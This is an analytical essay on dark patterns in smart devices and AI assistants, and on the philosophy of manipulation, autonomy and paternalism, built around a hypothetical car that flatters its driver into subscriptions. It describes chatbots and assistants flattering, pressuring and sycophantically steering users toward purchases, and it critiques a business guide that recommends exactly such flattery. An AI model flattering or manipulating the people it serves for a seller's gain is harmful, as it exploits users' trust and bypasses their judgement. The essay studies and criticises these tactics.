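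The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 for website designs that trick people into things they didn't mean to do, such as signing up for a recurring charge. Researchers have since broadened its meaning, and several European laws now use it. *Understanding Dark Patterns in Home IoT Devices* (Kowalcyzk, Gunawan and colleagues, 2023) still defines dark patterns as involving trickery. *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2024) also includes designs that work by making people feel guilt, fear or shame.

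### The same technique with a different beneficiary

Dark patterns and nudges often use the same techniques. An employer that enrols its staff in a pension by default and an app that shares its users' data by default both rely on people not changing the default. Alberts and colleagues say the main difference is that nudges typically promote the user's interests and dark patterns the provider's, but that the boundary can be fuzzy.

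Suppose a carmaker sells automatic parking for $10 a month through a tick box on the car's screen. Of every 100 buyers, 10 would tick the box themselves, but 40 would leave it ticked if the carmaker had already ticked it. Ticking it in advance therefore adds 30 subscribers and $300 a month. If parking is worth $15 a month to each of those 30 people, they gain $150 a month in total, and the pre-ticked box is a nudge that also makes money. If it is worth only $3 because they hardly use it, they lose $210 a month, and the box is a dark pattern. The 30 would probably include people of both kinds, so the same box can be a helpful nudge for some drivers and a dark pattern for others.

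### Intent, deception and harm

Tricking someone normally requires intent, which is hard to establish for a device. Kowalcyzk and colleagues often found that one button was more prominent than its alternative, and suspect that this comes from design templates rather than deliberate decisions. A language model could also pressure a customer without being told to. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, therefore judge designs from the user's perspective, whether or not anyone intended the effect. They point out that some chatbots have more dark patterns than others, which suggests that companies' design choices matter even if nobody chose the chatbot's exact words.

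If intent doesn't define dark patterns, something else must distinguish them from bad design. Designers call a design that backfires through oversight an anti-pattern. In *All ‘Dark patterns’ Are ‘Hostile patterns’*, Timms (2025) proposes hostility as the test. An interface is hostile if it undermines users' interests while serving those of the company behind it. A fridge menu that makes the volume control impossible to find is an anti-pattern, because the manufacturer gains nothing from it. A menu that hides the switch for turning off adverts is hostile even if an engineer put the switch there by accident, though the accident still affects how much blame the engineer deserves.

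A dark pattern doesn't have to deceive anyone either. Many devices offer "yes" and "not now" but not "no". "Not now" makes it plain that the question will come back, so nobody is misled, but some people will eventually give in. Alberts and colleagues avoid the alternative name "deceptive patterns" because the tactics they study don't always deceive.

Harm is harder to leave out. Suppose Dana gives in to the fifth reminder, buys automatic parking and loves it. She may have lost nothing except the chance to make up her own mind. If that counts as one of her interests, the reminders were hostile, but if every small annoyance counts, nearly every advert is hostile too. Including the buyer's intentions in the definition helps, because five reminders that wear down a firm decision not to buy are then a dark pattern even if the buyer is later pleased, while a single reminder to someone undecided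 is not.

### A survey of 57 smart-home devices

Kowalcyzk and colleagues looked for dark patterns in 57 products, including speakers, doorbells, televisions, health monitors and a Samsung fridge. They kept most of them in a laboratory laid out like a studio flat. Between October 2021 and June 2022, they reset each device to its factory settings and created a new account if it needed one. They then followed a script in which they set the device up, tried its features, went through its settings, and attempted to log out and delete the account. Afterwards, they searched about 20 hours of video for patterns such as preselected options, hidden costs and accounts that users can't delete.

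Every device had at least three different patterns. The paper gives the average as 9 in one place and as 10 to 11 in another. These devices were among the worst and the best:

| | Different patterns | Total instances |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fire TV | 25 | 79 |
| Amazon Echo Show 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Ring doorbell (2021, wired) | 19 | 90 |
| Google Nest Mini | 16 | 69 |
| Sengled smart hub | 3 | 3 |
| Oxylink oxygen monitor | 3 | 3 |

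Devices from Amazon, which owns Ring, and Google tended to have more dark patterns than those from other manufacturers. But the number could vary a lot between one company's products. Withings' blood pressure monitor had 19 different patterns, while its sleep tracker had only 3.

The totals are a rough guide to how bad a device is for its owner. The most common pattern, a more prominent button for one option, appeared about six times per device, and each instance counts as much as an account that nobody can delete. Devices with longer recordings also tended to have higher totals. The correlation was 0.59, so recording length statistically accounts for about 35% of the variation. Kowalcyzk and colleagues think richer interfaces have more room for dark patterns.

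The ranking may also reflect how the researchers divided the work. When several devices shared an app, the researchers explored it fully only once. The newer Ring doorbell had 90 instances of dark patterns, but an older one had at most 33, since it missed the top ten. Two researchers who labelled the same sample agreed only moderately. They scored 0.56 on whether a pattern was present and 0.42 on how often it appeared, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

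The list of patterns is broad enough to include unprompted suggestions and gamification, so Renault's offer of eco mode and Discovery's streaks might count even when they help the driver. The list has no entry for praise. The researchers finished testing before Amazon launched Alexa+, its AI voice assistant, and before Samsung put adverts on its fridges. Their survey shows that dark patterns were common in the kinds of devices that now have conversational assistants, but it can't show whether the assistants have made things better or worse.

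### Devices that nag, mother and sulk

A device that talks can put pressure on people in ways that a ticked box can't. Alberts and colleagues asked 80 English-speaking smartphone users to describe times when they disliked how an automated system had spoken to them. Eleven of these people then collected notifications that bothered them for a week, gave interviews and took part in workshops. The researchers found four manipulative tactics, illustrated here with invented lines from a car:

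| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Playing on emotions | "I'd miss our chats, Dana. Won't you renew?" |
| Being pushy | "You still haven't activated Premium. Do it now." |
| Mothering | "Somebody was out late! Let's find you a nice rest stop." |
| Passive aggression | "No upgrade again? Fine. It's your car." |

All four depend on the user treating the machine as someone whose feelings or opinions matter. Flattery comes closest to coaxing, which Alberts and colleagues class as playing on emotions. Participants were also put off by pleasantries that seemed insincere, especially when the company obviously stood to gain. The researchers count these pleasantries as anti-patterns because a company that wants to seem friendly doesn't mean to annoy people.

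Participants described what they disliked, so the study couldn't measure how common the tactics are or how well they work. It probably also missed successful flattery, because someone who bought a subscription after a compliment would have mentioned it only if they had noticed the connection and minded.

A May 2026 report by Joshi and colleagues for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, covers chatbots more systematically. It describes 37 dark patterns in five groups: exploiting data and memory, misleading users, prolonging use, creating false emotional connections and pressing people to pay. They consider sycophancy one of the few patterns new to chatbots. In an example of an older pattern, a ChatGPT message suggesting a break showed "Keep chatting" as a large black button and the way out, "This was helpful", as small plain text.

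Joshi and colleagues compiled the list from earlier research and added examples, so it shows what chatbots can do rather than how often they do it. Some entries are debatable. One example of drawing out personal information is a chatbot that asks for room dimensions after a question about furniture, though good furniture advice depends on room size. Joshi and colleagues accept that such questions can be helpful, and object mainly when they are persistent.

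They argue that a sales pitch is more worrying when people believe the chatbot is neutral or have become attached to it. This concern applies directly to embedded assistants. Dana's car might offer her a subscription in the same voice that has warned her about ice and low tyres all winter. She has good reason to believe the warnings, and may extend that trust to the offer.

### Carmakers' plans

Carscoops' *Your Car's New AI Assistant Is Very Friendly* reports that carmakers see AI assistants as an important channel for selling software. Future assistants could use data about the car and driver to recommend a service appointment or a stop for coffee. General Motors' software and subscription services are on pace to bring in $10.5 billion in 2026, according to *Automotive News* (cited by Carscoops). That total doesn't show how much an assistant has sold, but it does show how much business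 one could help with.

Stephanie Brinley, an analyst at Mobility Global, told Carscoops that carmakers assume people will use a friendlier assistant more, and that this is "probably an accurate assumption". People who use it more may then be more willing to buy what it offers, but this is less certain. In Scott-Sharoni's experiments, people liked a humanlike agent better but followed a robotic one more.

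Friendliness could still pay even if it made each offer slightly less persuasive:

sales = conversations × offers per conversation × share of offers accepted

A carmaker could profit from a friendlier assistant even if its charm persuades nobody to buy, because drivers who talk to it more often hear more offers. Suppose 1,000 drivers each talk to a plain assistant 20 times a month. It makes an offer in one conversation out of ten, and drivers accept 2% of offers, which gives 40 sales a month. If a friendlier assistant makes offers at the same rate but has 30 conversations a month with each driver, it makes 45 sales, even if drivers accept only 1.5% of its offers.

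### Adverts on speakers and fridges

Amazon has moved further than the carmakers. In 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that advertising on Alexa+ could help people discover products and be "a lever to drive revenue", as EMARKETER's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+* reported. Those adverts are now running. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to see mirrorless cameras and sees a sponsored one in the results. Amazon automatically enrols advertisers that already run sponsored campaigns with it.

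In June 2026, Amazon introduced adverts on its Echo Show speakers, which have screens, that let people buy something without leaving the conversation. In an example from Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), somebody looking for dinner on a Friday night sees an advert for Papa Johns. Alexa remembers the person's favourite toppings from earlier conversations, suggests a large pepperoni "for a relaxing night in" and places the order.

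This may be what the customer wants, and it saves time. But it removes most of the pauses in which people might compare prices or decide to cook. Amazon tells advertisers that it can follow an advert from the first viewing to the purchase, which would also help Amazon learn which approaches sell best. A company with that information could build the kind of hypernudge that Yeung described. Neither announcement mentions compliments, though nothing technical prevents Alexa from adding one.

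Samsung's fridge adverts are simpler. Fortune (2025) reported in September that the company was testing them in the United States. Tuohy (2025), in *Here's what ads on your $2,000 Samsung smart fridge will look like*, describes a panel that rotates every ten seconds between news, calendar events, the weather and an advert. Samsung planned to advertise its own products first, such as water filters, and left open whether other companies could advertise later. Samsung says that the adverts aren't personalised and that the fridges don't track people.

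The adverts were on by default. Owners could turn them off, but at first that removed the whole panel, including the weather. Android Authority's *Samsung has finally seen the light about ads on its smart fridges* (2025) reports that by late November, one owner had found that the forecast stayed after an update when the adverts were turned off. Samsung's *How to turn off ads on a Family Hub smart fridge* explains that owners can close a single advert or switch them all off in the settings.

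The original off switch was closer to a dark pattern than the adverts were, because owners had to give up something useful to turn the adverts off. With the updated switch, owners lose very little by refusing, at least if they know the switch exists. Tuohy objects more to the timing, because the adverts arrived after people had bought the fridges. She contrasts the fridges with Telly, a free television with a built-in advertising screen, whose owners accept the adverts as part of the deal.

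### A business guide to flattery

*The Wharton Blueprint for Effective AI Chatbots* (McKinlay and Puntoni, 2025) openly recommends flattering customers. It advises businesses to program chatbots with lines such as "This scarf would go perfectly with your winter coat!" and reports that people were 12.5% more likely to accept a product recommendation from an AI that flattered them than from one that didn't. It also suggests that companies give the guide to the AI behind their chatbot and tell it to follow the instructions, so a shop could adopt the technique in minutes.

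This is more direct evidence than most experiments on machine praise, because it concerns whether people accept a seller's suggestion. But the guide leaves out the sample size, the starting rate and whether anyone spent their own money. If 40% of people accepted the plain recommendation, a relative increase of 12.5% would raise that to 45%, while an increase of 12.5 percentage points would raise it to 52.5%.

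The compliments were also about the product. "This would suit your style" sounds like advice on whether to buy, so customers may have responded to the apparent advice rather than to the praise. A compliment on Dana's braking contains no advice about buying a subscription, so it might work less well.

McKinlay and Puntoni explain the result by people's belief that machines lack ulterior motives. Customers were less suspicious of flattery from a machine-like chatbot than from a humanlike one, so the guide recommends making a flattering chatbot seem like a machine. The chatbot has no ulterior motives, but the shop that programmed it does, and the technique works better if customers forget about the shop. Alberts and colleagues classify as dark patterns any designs that exploit a mistaken idea of a system, and this advice fits that description closely. To count as a dark pattern by Timms's standard,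 the design would also have to leave customers worse off, for example by getting them to buy scarves they didn't need.

The guide warns that customers may find flattery manipulative or insincere beyond some unknown point. It presents this as a limit on how well the technique works, not as an objection to using it.

### The sellers' reply

Sellers argue that relevant offers help people. Amazon Ads describes a parent telling Alexa they need the best lamp for a child's room. The parent has asked for a suggestion, and an advert for a suitable lamp is more useful than a billboard for something else. Even Tuohy, who doesn't want other companies' adverts in her home, sees some value in a device promoting its own features, because most owners use only a fraction of those features. A driver, for example, might be glad to learn that her car can warm its battery before a winter trip.

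A relevant product isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose three lamps would suit the room, and the parent would rate them 9, 8 and 6 out of 10 after a month of use. If the maker of the third pays the most for the advert, Alexa may suggest the worst of the three. A clear label would help the parent allow for this. Joshi and colleagues recommend labelling sponsored suggestions, which a speaker without a screen would have to do aloud.

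The other argument is that advertising lowers prices. An advert for a cheaper garage could save Dana money and push her dealer to charge less. This only works if competitors can reach the same customers, and a carmaker that controls the dashboard can keep them out. Advertising can also pay for part of a device, as it does with Telly. If adverts earned Samsung $10 a year from each fridge for ten years, strong competition could take up to $100 off the price. But people who had paid over $2,000 before the adverts arrived couldn't get that discount.

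Lower prices can also come at the expense of the customers who are easiest to persuade. If a carmaker sells 100 cars and persuades 20 buyers to spend $150 each on a subscription that is worthless to them, it can pass on all $3,000 by charging $30 less for every car. The average buyer then breaks even, but 80 buyers gain $30 each and the other 20 lose $120 each. If buyers subscribe because of flattery, those who respond most to compliments pay for everyone else's discount.

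### Three messages from Dana's car

Suppose the car tells Dana, "Your front brake pads are nearly worn out. They should last about another 1,500 kilometres." The carmaker may profit if she books a repair with its dealer, but she needs the information and any garage can check it. The warning would still be useful if the screen offered only a button for booking the dealer, as long as she could easily go elsewhere. It would become a dark pattern if the carmaker set it to appear too early in order to sell more brake pads.

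On another day it says, "Your free trial of automatic parking ends on Friday. It costs $15 a month after that. Do you want to keep it?" This is plainly a sales message, but that doesn't make it a dark pattern, because it gives the price and declining is as easy as accepting. It would be one if the assistant asked again every morning and offered only "yes" and "later" as answers.

Then, after a trip that scored 88, the car says, "Lovely smooth drive, Dana. A driver like you deserves Premium. Shall I start your free month?" The subscription then renews at $15 a month unless she cancels on a website. The missing price and the awkward cancellation would be dark patterns even without the compliment. If the carmaker fixed both problems but kept the praise, the message would still be a flattering nudge. The praise may be accurate, but it gives Dana no reason to want Premium, although "deserves"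 suggests that it does. Her score would be relevant to her decision if it had earned her a discount.

Whether the corrected message is still a dark pattern depends on whether it leads drivers to buy something they don't want. The carmaker could test this by randomly assigning 1,000 drivers to receive the offer with the compliment and another 1,000 to receive it without. Suppose 50 drivers accept the plain offer and 40 of them are still subscribers three months after the free trial. With the compliment, 80 accept and 45 are still subscribers. The compliment has produced 30 extra sign-ups but only 5 extra lasting customers, which suggests that most of the extra sign-ups came from people who didn't want Premium. This comparison works only if cancelling is easy, since otherwise drivers who regretted subscribing but couldn't cancel would be counted as satisfied customers.

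## Manipulation and autonomy

A compliment that sells Dana a subscription she doesn't want costs her money. But even if she buys Premium after the compliment, keeps it and likes it, some people would still object to how the car got her to say yes, and they would probably call it manipulation. Roughly, manipulation is influence that doesn't rely on good reasons, force or payment. This definition could cover a candlelit dinner as well as a confidence trick, and philosophers disagree about how to narrow it.

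### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion are more open, because people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

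Dana's car tells her, "A driver like you deserves Premium." Suppose the carmaker tried forty opening lines and kept this one because it sold the most subscriptions. On this account, the car manipulates Dana if she takes the remark for friendliness and has no easy way to find out otherwise, even though the compliment itself isn't hidden.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) focuses instead on how a manipulator tries to change people's attitudes. On this account, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to those relevant to the decision. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them.

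On this view, true statements can be manipulative. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, because she is easier to bully when she is anxious. The threat to her job is real but irrelevant to their decision, just as Dana's score of 88 is real but irrelevant to whether automatic parking is worth $15 a month.

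Charm is harder for this account to explain. Dana may know that Premium is poor value and say yes only because refusing feels rude after such a nice remark, in which case she has no false belief. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle counts flattery among the everyday forms of manipulation. According to the March 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Noggle now treats acting against one's own better judgement as a mistake too. On this view, manipulation is any attempt to influence people by getting them to make a mistake in their attitudes or their choice.

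Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation needn't be hidden. In an example Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, but feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. For Klenk, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method used shows the person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this "careless influence", but later preferred "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because "careless" made people think of lazy manipulators instead of cunning ones. The new word suits a company that tests forty compliments, because the company takes great care to find out which one works but may not mind whether any of them tells drivers anything useful.

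On Klenk's account, a manipulator is indifferent to reasons, much as Eylon and Heyd's flatterer is indifferent to merit and would pay a false compliment as readily as a true one. The account therefore covers a great deal of ordinary selling and parenting. Klenk accepts this and leaves open whether a manipulative act is wrong.

### What autonomy requires

Critics of manipulation usually object that it damages autonomy, a person's capacity to act on their own reasons and values. The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin explained what makes a desire someone's own by looking at what people want to want. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but also want not to be moved by that craving. In an influential 1971 essay on free will, Frankfurt argued that people act freely when they are moved by a desire they want to be moved by.

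Frankfurt gave little weight to where a desire came from. On his view, if the compliment makes Dana want Premium, and she is content on reflection to act on that desire, she acts of her own free will, however the carmaker produced the desire. Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. But Dworkin also thought that other people must not have subverted that reflection, for instance by deceiving or manipulating the person.

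The difference matters for a device that people keep for years. A single compliment that persuades Dana to buy a coffee leaves her as able to reflect as before. Several years of praise might convince her that she is an exceptional driver, and she would then use that belief to judge whether she needs to slow down. She might still pass Frankfurt's test of autonomy, because she would endorse her own driving. Dworkin's test could identify the problem, but only with a separate account of manipulation, because a definition of autonomy that already excludes manipulation can't explain what manipulation is.

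For Susser and colleagues, autonomy requires values that one would endorse on reflection and the ability to think a choice through, even if one doesn't examine every decision. Hidden influence interferes with this ability because Dana can't assess a motive she doesn't know she has.

### The argument against flattering nudges

The case that a flattering nudge wrongs its user can be set out in five premises:

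1. The device praises the user without regard to merit.
2. The praise is there to win acceptance of a request.
3. Being praised is no reason to do what the device requests.
4. Influence that works in this way is manipulation.
5. Manipulation wrongs people by bypassing their judgement.

If all five are true, the device wrongs people whom it flatters into agreeing, even if they are glad afterwards.

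Premise 1 is false for a car that mostly compliments good drives, but the other four premises lead to the same conclusion without it. An honest compliment on Dana's braking is no better a reason to buy automatic parking than a dishonest one. Premise 1 adds a separate complaint, that the car misleads her about her driving. A carmaker that made its compliments accurate would answer only that complaint.

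Premise 2 seems to condemn good manners. People often soften a request with a kind word, as in "You're so good with computers, could you look at mine?" The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose work is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks much of this is manipulation, but harmless and useful for getting along. Alberts (2024) writes in *Designing Social Actors* that too much flattery can seem manipulative and too much honesty can seem rude.

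The reply is that courtesy usually makes a request easier to refuse as well as more pleasant to hear. "Only if you have time" gives the other person a way out, while "a driver like you deserves Premium" makes refusal feel like turning down an honour. One test is whether the carmaker would keep the compliment if it pleased drivers but didn't increase sales. It works even if software chose the wording by trial and error and nobody at the company decided to flatter anyone. If a model praises everyone by default, as the career-reflection agent did, premise 2 may be false even though the user hears the same words.

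A defender could also point out that many requests are justified anyway. Gentle braking is safer, so Dana has a good reason to do it whatever the car says about her. But the compliment still isn't a reason, so premise 3 still holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator may get people to do the right thing for the wrong reason. This can cause practical problems, since a driver who brakes gently to go on being "one of the best" may hesitate when a dog runs out and she needs to brake hard.

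Premise 3 has exceptions. If a car accurately praises a learner's reversing and suggests a harder manoeuvre, the learner's skill is a reason to try it. By the same logic, accurate praise for Dana's parking would be a reason not to pay for a car that parks itself.

One objection to premise 4 is that people see through canned praise. Susser and colleagues would say that the car has only attempted to manipulate Dana if she knows about the influence, because she can then allow for it. Klenk replies that what a manipulator does shouldn't depend on how alert the victim is. A salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride is doing the same thing whether or not the buyer notices. Seeing through the praise also may not protect Dana, since Chan and Sengupta found that insincere flattery keeps some of its effect on people who discount it.

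A more serious difficulty is that much innocent influence doesn't work by giving reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of dressing up for an interview and showing smokers graphic pictures of what smoking does. If these count as manipulation, premise 4 is safe but premise 5 is false, because nobody wrongs an employer by wearing a suit. If they don't, premise 4 needs a narrower definition of manipulation. The argument works only if "manipulation" has the same meaning in both premises. Noggle's 1996 account handles this difficulty best. A picture of a diseased lung draws attention to a danger relevant to the decision to smoke, while the compliment draws attention to a score irrelevant to the decision to buy.

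### Whether flattery bypasses judgement

Adults may enjoy flattery and still decide for themselves. In the invented trial of the Premium offer, 920 of the 1,000 drivers who heard the compliment declined. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulators leave their victims a choice and rely on them to make it. She adds that people welcome much manipulation, especially in romance, so an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily reject it.

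Buss is right that "bypassing" is too strong a word for what a compliment does. Renzo improves premise 5 by saying that a manipulator exploits people's judgement for the manipulator's own ends. Dana still thinks about the offer, but the carmaker has arranged for her pride to count in favour of accepting it. Renzo also applies this account to manipulators who mean well, because they too impose an end of their own, which is that the other person should reach a particular goal.

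Sophie Gibert, also discussed in the encyclopedia, argues that manipulation is wrong only when it violates some independent right, so a critic of Dana's car would have to say which right a compliment violates. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) objects on grounds of welfare, because manipulation lets an outsider who probably knows less choose for the person who has to live with the result. This objection applies more strongly to some of the car's requests than to others. The carmaker may know more than Dana about how she brakes, but she knows better what else she could do with $15 a month.

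Klenk and Hancock (2019) also doubt that philosophy alone can settle premise 5. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, they reply to Susser and colleagues that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous.

Such a test is possible for one part of autonomy, the ability to respond to reasons. A carmaker could offer Premium to some drivers at $5 a month and to others at $25, with or without a compliment. Suppose that without the compliment, 40% accept at $5 and 10% at $25, while with it, 45% accept at $5 and 30% at $25. The higher price then reduces acceptance by 30 percentage points without the compliment but only 15 with it, so flattered drivers respond half as much to price, which ought to matter to their decision. If the compliment instead raised both acceptance rates by five points, drivers would be a little more willing to buy but just as sensitive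 to price, and Premise 5 would be much harder to defend.

Susser and colleagues would still object in the second case, because they think the harm lies in how people come to decide, whatever the outcome. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify the harm, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save that person's life. Many philosophers similarly hold that manipulation counts against an action but does not always make it wrong overall. One compliment about braking is a very small wrong, if it is a wrong at all. Susser and colleagues worry that such influence could become a routine part of daily life, and a house full of talking appliances might produce dozens of these compliments a day.

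### Hard cases

The three accounts agree about a secretly tested sales compliment, but they come apart in other cases. The table shows whether each would count the device's praise as manipulation:

| | Hidden influence | Faulty attitudes | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver sets up flattery to improve her own braking | No, while she remembers | No | Yes, if she chose it only because it works |
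| A car announces its flattery before a sales offer | No, if the driver understands | Yes, if it is meant to sway her anyway | Yes |
| A car saves a true compliment and an offer for a weak moment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A toothbrush flatters a young child into brushing | Usually | Not if it only makes brushing appealing | Yes |
| A speaker flatters a person with dementia into taking tablets | Usually | Yes, if it plants a false belief | Yes |

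A driver named Dana might tell her car, "Flatter me shamelessly if it gets me to brake gently." Noggle compares manipulation with the work of a psychologist who uses conditioning to give patients desires that match their own beliefs about what they should do. He calls this therapy, even though the psychologist isn't giving them reasons. Frankfurt's test gives a similar result, because Dana wants her vanity to move her. Klenk's definition oddly implies that Dana is manipulating her future self, since she chose the flattery for its effect, but it is hard to see whom she wrongs.

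The driver's permission covers only braking. If the carmaker used the same flattering voice to sell her automatic parking, it would be taking advantage of a weakness she had disclosed for another purpose. She must also be able to withdraw her permission, which would be harder if the setting took ten minutes to find.

Timing can turn a true compliment into manipulation on all three accounts. Suppose Dana's watch sends the car data showing that she slept for four hours, and the car waits until that evening to give her an accurate compliment and make its offer. Susser and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a psychiatrist targets people who seem depressed with adverts at the times of day when they feel worst, though the adverts could be entirely truthful. Embedded assistants are unusually well placed to exploit timing because they can monitor sleep, heart rate and driving.

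The same data can also serve the user. A running coach might save a true remark about someone's progress until she is about to give up on her own goal. Her progress is relevant to whether she should carry on, and she is likely to overlook it when she is tired. A coach that timed the remark because of this would be helping her see a reason to continue, so neither Noggle nor Klenk would have to call it manipulation.

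A talking toothbrush that tells a four-year-old "You're the best brusher in the world!" is flattering the child. Klenk suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly, because the children don't yet grasp reasons well enough for explanations to work. Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts support a similar conclusion, since a small child can't yet do much of the reflection that autonomy requires. But the child has to learn to reflect, and praise alone doesn't help with that, so the toothbrush could add that the back teeth get holes first. If it used the same praise to get the child to ask for a new cartoon voice, the child's age would no longer excuse the flattery, because the sale would depend on the child's inability to judge the offer.

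Suppose Margaret has dementia and her family buys a speaker because she forgets her tablets. It tells her she is marvellous at remembering them, then reminds her to take them. Some people with dementia can follow a simple reason, and flattering them instead treats them as less capable than they are. Others forget the reason within minutes. Unlike a child, Margaret has a lifetime of values. If she always hated being babied, she has a stronger complaint than someone who enjoyed being fussed over. She could record her wishes while she is still able to, which would make her case more like that of Dana, who set up the flattery herself. But Dana can switch hers off, and Margaret may come to dislike the praise without remembering that she asked for it. Whether the benefit to her health would justify the flattery anyway is a question about paternalism.

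### Whether disclosure removes the wrong

Suppose Dana's car says, "Drivers are more likely to buy after a compliment, so here's one. Lovely drive, Dana. Would you like Premium?" If hiding the influence were the only wrong, this disclosure would remove it, provided that Dana understood. Susser and colleagues set a high standard for understanding, which requires people to know who is trying to influence them, by what strategy and why. Typical notices tend either to leave out what matters or to bury it in detail. A paragraph in the terms of service would fail this standard. So would a notice that only the account holder sees, because Sam drives the car too. Margaret might need to hear the explanation every time, and a four-year-old wouldn't understand it.

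On the other two accounts, even a perfect announcement may not be enough. Noggle points out that people can know someone is tempting them and still give in. Klenk imagines a marketing expert who has no plans for children and starts to see adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She understands exactly how the targeting works but still begins to doubt her decision. Dana's carmaker would have no commercial reason to include the announced compliment unless it expected the compliment to work, in which case it would still be relying on something that gives her no reason to buy.

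Klenk also warns that treating secrecy as the whole problem shifts the burden to the victim. If people can prevent manipulation by noticing it, those who fail to notice may seem partly to blame, and governments may prefer educating the public to restraining companies. Dana would then have to stay on guard against her own car, even when she is tired and driving home.

With disclosure, the carmaker no longer wrongs Dana by misleading her about why the car compliments her, and she can discount the compliment or turn the feature off. But the compliment is still irrelevant to the purchase. The carmaker could address that more directly by praising her driving on days when it has nothing to sell, and by limiting its offers to the price and a description of what Premium does.

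## Paternalism and health devices

Margaret's family bought the speaker that flatters her into taking her tablets because they wanted to help her, not to sell her anything. People often call this kind of help paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for the charge. One party acts paternalistically towards another if the action

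1. interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy,
2. happens without that person's consent, and
3. happens only because the first party believes it will do the person good.

Many devices fail at least one of these conditions. If Dana asks her watch to nag her about running, she has consented. If a coffee chain pays for her car to suggest a stop, nobody is acting for her good, so the suggestion isn't paternalism, though it may be manipulation or a dark pattern. An insurer's driving coach is harder to classify because the insurer wants both to keep Dana safe and to avoid paying for crashes. The word "only" in the third condition excludes nearly every company, and Dworkin himself asks whether it is too strict. A looser test is whether the insurer would still coach her if it gained nothing.

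The first condition, interference, is the hardest to apply to praise. Dworkin counts threats and lies as clear cases of interference, but not a warning label on a cigarette packet. An accurate compliment takes nothing away from Dana, so it hardly interferes with her. Margaret's speaker tells her she is marvellous at remembering her tablets when she actually forgets them, which is closer to a lie. If she never agreed to this, the praise probably meets the first two conditions, and her family's motive meets the third. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that includes interfering with someone's decision-making, which might cover even a true compliment meant to sway a choice.

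Dworkin thinks lying to people for their own good is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. He gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a placebo, which distorts the patient's reasoning but may improve their health. In Margaret's case, the flattery should be compared with a plain reminder. If "It's time for your tablets" works as well, the false praise adds no benefit that could justify it.

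### Better off, as judged by themselves

Thaler and Sunstein call the philosophy behind nudges libertarian paternalism. It is libertarian because a nudge leaves every option open, and paternalistic because it aims to make people better off, "as judged by themselves", so a nudge should help people reach goals they already have. Dworkin thinks "benevolence" would describe the philosophy almost as well, since most nudges don't interfere with anyone's liberty.

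The case for such nudges starts from weakness of will. Many people have a present bias, which means that they give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often model this by multiplying all later costs and benefits by a number below 1. Suppose a patient must wear an uncomfortable mask at night. It costs her 3 units of discomfort at bedtime and brings 5 units of benefit the next day, and she counts anything later at half its value:

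value at bedtime = 0.5 × 5 − 3 = −0.5

value when planning a week ahead = 0.5 × (5 − 3) = +1

Every Sunday she plans to wear the mask all week, but she leaves it off each night. A compliment worth 0.6 units of pleasure as she puts the mask on would change her mind. A badge the next morning would need to be worth more than 1 unit, because at bedtime she halves its value too. If she later says she is glad she wore the mask, a defender of the praise can point out that it helped her do what she had planned and that she still approves of having done so.

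The economist Robert Sugden doubts that "as judged by themselves" settles such cases. The patient judges the mask worthwhile on Sunday but not at bedtime, and the phrase doesn't specify which judgement counts. Sugden thinks people may have no consistent preferences beneath their inconsistent choices, so the designer of a nudge decides which choices are mistakes. The patient may also want to be healthier without wanting a company to steer them towards health.

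Sunstein replied that people's own judgement is often clear enough, as when a driver follows a GPS, and that many people recognise their own problems with self-control. But he accepted that the standard may give no single answer when a nudge changes what people later prefer. Praise could easily do this. A patient congratulated every morning for six months may approve of the treatment partly because she enjoys being good at it. Approval from patients who used the mask without praise would be better evidence.

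In a 2010 article, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued that respecting people's freedom means letting them control how they evaluate their options, as well as keeping every option open. When a nudge exploits a flaw in someone's thinking, the choice partly reflects the designer's tactics. Hausman and Welch did not object to giving people information or reasons. By this standard, an app could tell the patient that the mask cut her breathing interruptions from 30 an hour to 3, but giving her a badge would be more questionable.

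Dworkin discusses the related worry that a nudge can leave a bad habit of thought in place because it produces a good result. Someone who wears a mask to protect a streak may lose the reason to continue when the streak ends. Telling people about the nudge wouldn't fix this, but it may do little to weaken its effect. Dworkin cites a study of decisions about end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew about it.

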